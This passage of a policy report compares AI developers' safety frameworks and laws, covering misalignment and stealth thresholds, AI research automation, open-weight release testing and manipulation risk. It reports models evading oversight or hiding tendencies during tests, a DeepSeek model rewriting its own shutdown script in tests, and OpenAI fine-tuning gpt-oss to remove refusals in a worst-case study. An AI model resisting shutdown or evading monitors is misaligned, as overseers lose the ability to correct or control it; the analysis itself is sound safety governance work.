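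Once a model reaches the new level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, suggests that the company merged the two areas because they involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. The post supports the tracked levels because they make the company act before a risk becomes severe. But it calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it. It describes this as arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

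The criticism is fair, because Google DeepMind doesn't say which "basic oversight mechanisms" a model must be able to get around, or how reliably. The level applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model might significantly undermine human control, and whether it can rule this out depends partly on how thoroughly it investigates. When evidence is poor, a cautious reader of that wording would assume that a model has reached the level, but a less cautious one could conclude that it hasn't after a few tests in which nothing went wrong.

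Google DeepMind can accept the misalignment risk from a model at this level if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This is another weakness because a model at this level may by definition be good at recognising its situation and avoiding oversight, so it might hide such tendencies during a test.

### Measuring autonomy by research ability

AI research ability has practical advantages as a measure. In biology, a company has to worry that attackers will work harder than its own testers to elicit dangerous abilities from a model. In AI research, Google DeepMind doubts that any outside group will put in much more effort than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. Anthropic finds AI research easier to assess than most other kinds, and thinks current systems are probably well suited to doing AI research.

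Anthropic also warns that research automation could make the threats behind its other thresholds develop very quickly. Self-replication alone would not have this effect, because copies of a mediocre model are no better than the original at designing weapons or AI systems. A developer would use a model to automate its research before releasing that model, so a research threshold draws attention to dangers inside the company that a release test might miss.

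A model can be poor at research and still be hard to shut down. If it could earn money, rent servers and copy itself, it would have met Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level, but it might not reach any of either company's current research thresholds. Anthropic's misalignment threshold would not clearly cover it either, because a model running on rented servers may have no access to sensitive assets and nobody who relies on it. Google DeepMind's stealth level comes closer, but it concerns a model's ability to evade oversight rather than to support itself.

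When a threshold is based on the pace of progress, it is also difficult to say which model has crossed it. A company's research speeds up because of many models, along with its staff, computers and working methods. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from any one model. In biology, testers can run an uplift study on a particular model, but no company can rerun a year of its research without AI for comparison.

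The evidence also arrives late. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. The best argument for letting Anthropic act on forecasts is that they could give an earlier warning, but they are harder to check, as the November announcement showed.

### What the thresholds require

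When its models reach the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models tend to behave, and better internal efforts to find ways around its safeguards. It will report on this work in its Risk Reports, which at least one independent expert will review.

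Most of this is aimed at dangers inside the company. Anthropic had explained why in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders. It wrote that the main threat from a model at AI R&D-4 was "autonomous internal sabotage", which generally does not require stealing the weights.

Anthropic recommends much stronger protection for model weights across the industry at the automated research threshold. It recommends roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, that ranks security by how capable an attacker it should stop. Anthropic considers that level necessary against well-resourced attackers, but has not promised to reach it by itself.

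Google DeepMind uses the same scale. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, with measures that prevent an employee acting alone from accessing the weights. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate a research team, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level. For the stealth level, it requires adequate protection but doesn't set a security level.

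When a model reaches either of Google DeepMind's research thresholds, the company must also complete a safety case before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use. A model that has reached only the stealth level needs a simpler risk assessment. The company can continue developing a model without meeting these deployment requirements, but its security requirements still apply.

Anthropic has become less strict about when it must stop developing or deploying a model. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy or even store a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had found them adequate. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has built or will soon build a model that crosses the automated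 research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has shown that its catastrophic risks are contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

The November announcement alone therefore did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The obligation also required clear evidence about Anthropic's competitors, who have a strong incentive to keep their progress secret. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

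### Whether the thresholds cover publishing weights

None of these thresholds forbids a developer from publishing a model's weights. Anthropic's policy covers harm through its products and through stolen weights, but not deliberate publication. This omission is understandable because Anthropic keeps its leading models on its own servers, but it makes the policy a poor template for developers that publish their weights.

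Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind has allowed itself to relax the recommended security level if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". In version 3.1, this exception covers the stealth level and both research thresholds, as well as biology, cyber and manipulation. The company doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits against the risks.

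The exception is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's reasons for protecting weights. Publishing a model's weights would give everyone unrestricted access to it, and Google DeepMind warns that such access to a model that can fully automate AI research "could be catastrophic" if there is no effective defence against rapidly improving AI systems.

The rules for deployment may be a stronger barrier to publishing a model's weights. Google DeepMind counts any release outside the company as an external deployment, so before publishing a model it would still need to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For the research and stealth levels, its main examples of safeguards are monitoring, auditing, limiting what a model can do and training it to behave well. Little of this would still work once the weights were public. On a strict reading, Google DeepMind could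 almost never publish a model that had reached one of these levels, but the framework leaves that judgement to the company.

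## 2025 to 2026: what developers tested before releasing weights

OpenAI had to make this kind of judgement in August 2025, when it published the weights of two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger fits on a single high-end graphics chip, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, was below the High threshold in all three tracked categories.

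That result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after retraining the model, so OpenAI also asked whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Reports on Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 used how often a model refused unsafe requests to estimate its possible harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They tried to find the most harmful version of gpt-oss that an attacker could make.

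OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Playing that role, its researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then made one version as good as they could at biology, with access to a web browser, and another as good as they could at hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not publish either version.

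For biology, they compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run further tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
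| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

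On the long answers, the fine-tuned model beat the experts, who scored roughly 20%. It did worse than experts at fixing protocols, which is closer to what a novice in a laboratory would need.

The attack achieved much less in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, no model completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

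They attributed the small gain to general weaknesses in the model. It managed its time poorly, misused its tools and gave up too early, and more practice at hacking did not fix these problems. It had also never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several sets of biology texts. It did not cut the biology texts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. This complicates the case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data, but it doesn't contradict the stronger results for filtering in the *International AI Safety Report*, because halving a body of text is much milder than removing it. The result shows that developers can't assume a filter has worked without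 testing the model.

### The reasons for the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with some of the best training methods available. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, that conclusion was enough to allow the release.

The argument relied heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly no better, so it was presumably below High too. This was convincing for cybersecurity, where both models were far from the threshold, but the margin was thinner in biology. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of High in February 2025, and by July it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High. A model that matches o3 on SecureBio's tests may also be close to High.

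Wallace and colleagues also list several reasons why a real attacker might get better performance from the model than they did, including that they used small training sets and simple tools. If they had underestimated the model's capabilities, OpenAI could not recall the weights.

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work. OpenAI found these newer models capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models in biology. Gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, before those releases.

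OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But a test against the best existing open model gets easier to pass with every release, so Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well. OpenAI did this by applying the High threshold.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test. The reviewers could advise on the method, but OpenAI made the decision to publish.

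### What OpenAI did not test

OpenAI reported no test of how persuasive gpt-oss was, either as released or after fine-tuning. The company had removed persuasion from its framework's tracked categories four months earlier, which explains the omission. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to rate the model's persuasiveness before releasing it. The rating would probably not have blocked the release, because OpenAI's stronger closed models had scored only Medium, but the public would have learned something about a model that OpenAI could not monitor after release.

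The closest OpenAI's model card comes to testing for political manipulation is a test of whether users can trick the model into producing abuse, disinformation or hate. The larger model responded safely 99.3% of the time. But the test measures refusals in the published version, and Wallace and colleagues consider that kind of evidence inadequate for open weights. OpenAI's only safeguard against political manipulation was its usage policy.

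The list also accounts for the absence of tests for nuclear weapons, self-replication and sandbagging, which were all research categories.

Although OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement as a risk category, it tested it less thoroughly than cybersecurity. It ran the released gpt-oss model on programming and research tasks but did not try to fine-tune it to do better. OpenAI's reason was that gpt-oss was nowhere near the High capability threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. The cybersecurity results support that view, since extra training did little to improve the model's ability to carry out long tasks.

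### Google, Meta and Thinking Machines

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which assesses a closed model, covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. If Google assessed an open model under the same framework, it would have to consider manipulation, which OpenAI left out when it assessed gpt-oss.

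Google's Gemma 4 open models are small by frontier standards. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, though human raters rated the models about as highly as larger open models. A developer can more easily argue that small models fall short of a severe-risk threshold, but gpt-oss-20b is in the same size range, and Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

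Meta's list of tracked risks had grown since its first framework. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed Muse Spark, a closed model, for chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its new Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports.

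The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 was demanding. A month earlier, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had put the previous version at the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, although its loss-of-control risk was moderate or lower. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 after adding several layers of protection, which it judged sufficient to reduce every risk to moderate. To publish the weights of an equally capable model under the same standard, Meta would have to show that the model's risk was moderate without any protections that run on Meta's servers.

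Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, tested for more kinds of harm than OpenAI had. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests on CBRN, cyber attacks and general misuse, and a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. One, Apollo Research, looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test. Another looked at conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. The company did not name persuasion as a separate area.

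Thinking Machines also based its decision on marginal risk, concluding that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It went further than OpenAI by arguing that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals. It therefore considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use.

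### The Shanghai framework and persuasion

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, included persuasion in version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They released it in July 2025, three months after OpenAI had dropped the category. The framework is a model for developers in general and binds only companies that adopt it.

The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested models in seven areas, including persuasion, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests. An update in February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covered five areas: cyber attacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Unusually, it kept persuasion but dropped biology.

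Version 2.0 of the framework sets "red lines", which are outcomes that developers must not allow, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. The red lines cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Persuasion therefore remained on the list throughout. Self-replication no longer has its own heading and presumably comes under loss of control.

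In November 2026 Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.ai published a companion for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model's weights in full. It should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and it should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line.

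They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. This lower threshold applies to the model's ability as released, so a developer that tests a version fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI did, has already made part of the adjustment. The acceptable level also depends on how well society can cope, for instance how fast companies can fix software flaws, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next.

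Tse and colleagues also see a particular persuasion risk in open models. A company that hosts a model can mark its output as AI-generated, but people who run the model themselves can remove the marks, which makes a disinformation campaign cheaper to run and harder to trace. This risk weakens OpenAI's case for leaving persuasion to other measures, because the records of digital origin it supports are least useful for the models it gives away.

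Tse and colleagues adopt the red line for loss of control but leave it out of the risks they analyse because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes it worse. Some evidence appeared the same month. Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download a model run it without those safeguards. This is one behaviour in one set of tests, but Tse and colleagues promised to add loss of control if such evidence emerged.

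### Weights held back

No developer is confirmed to have withheld a model's weights because the model crossed a threshold in its framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have placed closed models above their thresholds, but they sell access to those models and had announced no plan to publish their weights. These cases show that a threshold can trigger safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether one would stop an open release.

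Meta had published its previous leading models but kept Muse Spark's weights closed, probably not because of the high threshold. The weights were already closed in April 2026, three months before Meta reported that version 1.1 had reached that threshold. *Life After Llama* attributes the change to commercial strategy, as Meta was running a private preview of an API for the model and positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta also promised in August to open version 1.2, which suggests that it did not regard this line of models as permanently too dangerous to publish.

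The clearest case of a developer delaying a release for safety was Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained it specifically for this work. A year earlier, OpenAI had been unable to make gpt-oss much better at hacking.

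During the delay, selected security companies tested the model under controlled conditions, and Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. It then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, as saying that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

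The delay probably did little to make the model's refusals harder to remove, but it gave defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers could use the model to exploit them. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in widely used software, over 1,000 of them serious. Open models also help defenders directly. Axios reported that Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to investigate a breach after closed American models had refused to help.

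Z.ai also had a financial reason to wait. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, points out that a developer can charge for access while demand is highest, before anyone can run the model for free. The two-week gap is consistent with either reason. The safety reason is still credible, because Z.ai stated it in advance and kept the most sensitive hacking features from ordinary customers, which would not maximise sales. But Z.ai did not name a threshold that GLM-5.3 had crossed. It published its open-weight framework with Concordia three months later, citing the delay as an example of a staged release.

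DeepSeek, which had no public framework in 2025, has since adopted rules that could lead it to withhold weights. Its policy of 3 December 2026 draws on the Shanghai framework's red lines and covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test for all four risks, without the safeguards that run on its servers, in every model it plans to publish. ChinaTechNews reports that approval for the hosted service does not count as approval to release the weights.

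In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with its rivals, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Further analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
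| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and committee approval |

Once any developer publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek can place a new model at L1 that it would previously have placed at L2. The red lines are meant to limit this loosening, since they describe outcomes that remain unacceptable whatever other companies have released. A committee of at least seven people decides on models at L2 and above. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and it invites outside experts when it considers this necessary.

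## July 2025 to May 2026: manipulation and loss of control enter the lists

The developers in these cases chose for themselves which risks to test for before releasing a model. In July 2025, governments began to make part of that choice. The European Union published a code of practice that names four risks, including manipulation and loss of control, and California passed a law that defines catastrophic risk. By the end of May 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all revised their frameworks or written new ones.

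The additions differ in how much they can do to a release:

| Date | Document | Addition | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Harmful manipulation and loss of control | Either can block it, at a level of risk that the company sets |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Models that evade control or commit serious crimes unsupervised | The law sets no limit of its own, but large developers must follow their published rules |
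| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Can block it |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyber offence, AI sabotage and loss of control, in a document written for regulators | Anthropic's announcement mentions levels and safeguards but no rule for stopping a release |
| April 2026 | Meta's framework, version 2 | Loss of control | Can block it until safeguards work |
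| April 2026 | Meta's framework, version 2 | Nuclear and radiological risk; physical autonomy | None: Meta only studies them |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control | Can block it, though most of the levels are provisional |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Harmful manipulation | Very little: OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release |

### The four risks in the EU Code

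The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks, and the chairs who led the drafting expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

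The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which specifies four risks that a company must always assess:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Help with attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to attempt |
| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
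| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals |
| Harmful manipulation | The strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions |

The commitments made at Seoul in 2024 let each company choose which risks its framework covered. A company that adopts the safety chapter must cover all four and also look for others, such as risks to public mental health or risks from concentrations of power.

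The Code lists manipulation because its drafters used a broader test than Meta or OpenAI did. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to count as systemic, but neither is required. The test sets no minimum number of deaths or level of damage, and it covers risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A slow manipulation campaign that damaged a country's democracy could therefore qualify, although it would probably fail OpenAI's severity test and might fail its test for instantaneous or irremediable harm.

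For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria only for risks outside the four. It must then decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguards that might fail. If they aren't, the company can't proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them.

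Suppose a company sets a manipulation level at the point where a model changes voters' minds as effectively as a skilled canvasser. Under the Code, it would have to test a new model against that level before putting it on the EU market, using methods at least as good as the best available. If the model reached that level and the safeguards were too weak, the company would have to hold the model back, just as it would for biological risk.

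The company still chooses where to set the level and how much risk to accept, so a lenient company could satisfy the wording by setting a level that no model will reach for years. Regulators can see more of its reasoning than before. The company must justify its criteria, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it, and send a report on each model before selling it. It must usually bring in independent evaluators too. The public may see only a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive details.

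The Code allows open-weight releases. It suggests holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard, and it calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, depending on how the company plans to release the model. It also drops the requirement to protect a model against theft if a more capable model's weights are already public. The Code applies this marginal-risk argument only to security. A company releasing a model weaker than its rivals' must still assess all four risks, although it can do less work if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment.

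### Who accepted the Code

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes that chapter as optional for companies that neither have a systemic-risk model nor plan to build one, so some of the smaller signatories may not have committed to it.

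Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not listed as signatories either. The Code therefore covers some companies that publish weights, such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, but leaves out four of the most important ones. These four must still meet the AI Act's duties for any systemic-risk model they offer in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

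The Code was awkward for OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its own framework only three months earlier. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign and cited its updated Preparedness Framework as part of its safety record. It didn't mention that the Code would require it to assess manipulation.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

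California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

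- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not on this list. The definition would not cover a government using a persuasive model to swing a foreign election, however much political damage that did. It also would not cover a scam in which criminals used a model to write convincing messages but ran the operation themselves, because people would be supervising it.

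Some manipulation falls within the definition. The law counts "theft by false pretense" as theft, so a model that ran a scam by itself could qualify if the victims lost more than $1 billion. It isn't clear whether thousands of small thefts would count as a single incident. A model that persuaded its operators to give it more freedom might also qualify, as evading control, if the result was deadly or expensive enough. Lawmakers clearly had this kind of deception in mind, because developers must report any model that, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

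SB 53 also covers less cyber risk than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's thresholds do. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision, while most company frameworks base their cyber thresholds on how much a model would help human hackers.

SB 53 excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which resembles the net new test that Meta and OpenAI use. But the other source can't be a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). So a developer can't argue, as Meta could under its first framework, that its model adds nothing because a rival's model already gives the same answers.

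Under the law, each large developer writes its own thresholds, and must publish its framework and comply with it. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, but releasing a model when the framework rules it out would break the law. This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. The rule also covers open weights, because the law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model.

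A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law sets no standard for that justification, so a sentence as short as the one OpenAI gave for dropping persuasion might be enough.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attributed the new threshold to the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people. The timing suggests a connection to the EU's Code, which had been published ten weeks earlier and which Google had signed, but they did not mention it.

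A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of their interactions with it, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. The threshold concerns people who misuse a persuasive model. The company treats models that deceive their overseers on their own initiative as a misalignment risk.

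This definition is easier to test than the High level on OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale, because researchers can measure whether people change their beliefs after talking to a model. It is much harder to show that those changes would lead to severe harm, and the framework doesn't name the high-stakes contexts or give a score that would count as substantial.

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company develops safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and user identity checks, and tests how well they work. It then writes a safety case. Google can release the model generally only after an internal governance body has accepted the remaining risk, so manipulation can block a release in the same way as a biological or cyber threat.

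That body can take other companies' models into account. If a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This could weaken the threshold considerably, because many companies don't test for manipulation before release and may have no specific safeguards against it.

Google accepts the main factual argument for excluding persuasion from other frameworks, that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. But it concludes only that developers should not have to adopt security measures so strict that they hold back innovation. It recommends the same level of protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that has crossed Google's CBRN or cyber threshold.

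The company also calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. In April 2026 it added a lower, tracked level for CBRN but not for manipulation. A very persuasive model just below the threshold therefore triggers no special safeguards against manipulation under the framework.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework still omitted persuasion, so the company now had two different lists of risks.

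OpenAI's new list has the same four categories as the EU Code. OpenAI also added parts of the Californian definition to its loss-of-control category, which includes unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list looks more like a combination of two legal texts than a fresh judgement about which risks matter most.

OpenAI also used much lower figures for severe harm in the new framework than in the Preparedness Framework. The new framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The financial figure in the Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher.

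This had surprisingly little effect on the capability thresholds. The new framework has three CBRN tiers, and the upper two are essentially the High and Critical thresholds that OpenAI wrote for much larger disasters. If OpenAI had started from an incident with 50 deaths, it might have set a lower threshold for help with chemical weapons, for instance, because a chemical attack can kill 50 people without approaching the scale of a pandemic.

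The lower figure does not explain the return of manipulation either, because an influence campaign may do great damage without killing anyone or destroying property. OpenAI allows for such harm by listing the 50 deaths and the $1 billion as examples of severe harm instead of a minimum. It defines harmful manipulation to include election interference and attempts to undermine democratic processes, which were its main concerns about persuasion in 2023.

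OpenAI sets three tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation it publishes no tiers and says that it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach. It believes monitoring after deployment may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand. In the section on manipulation, OpenAI says that "this risk tier" may change, but it doesn't describe one.

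Under the framework's general rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level without further safeguards. In principle this covers manipulation, but OpenAI has not said what level of manipulative ability would be unacceptable, and it doesn't plan to rely on tests before release to find out. The rule therefore seems unlikely to block a model for manipulation, except perhaps after an earlier version has caused problems.

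This also seems to fall short of the EU Code, which requires both measurable levels for manipulation and model evaluations before release. The Code also requires monitoring, but not as a substitute for either. But the published document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail. As in 2025, OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring applies only to models it hosts.

OpenAI did more on loss of control. At Tier 2, a model performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its chain of thought. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. These tiers cover several abilities that the Preparedness Framework lists only as research categories, such as sandbagging and long-range autonomy. They could therefore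 block a release that the older framework would allow, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. The public document doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires.

Nuclear weapons returned much as manipulation did. They are part of the CBRN category, but its upper two tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI gives the same reasons as in 2025.

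### Anthropic's compliance document

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy several months before OpenAI did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

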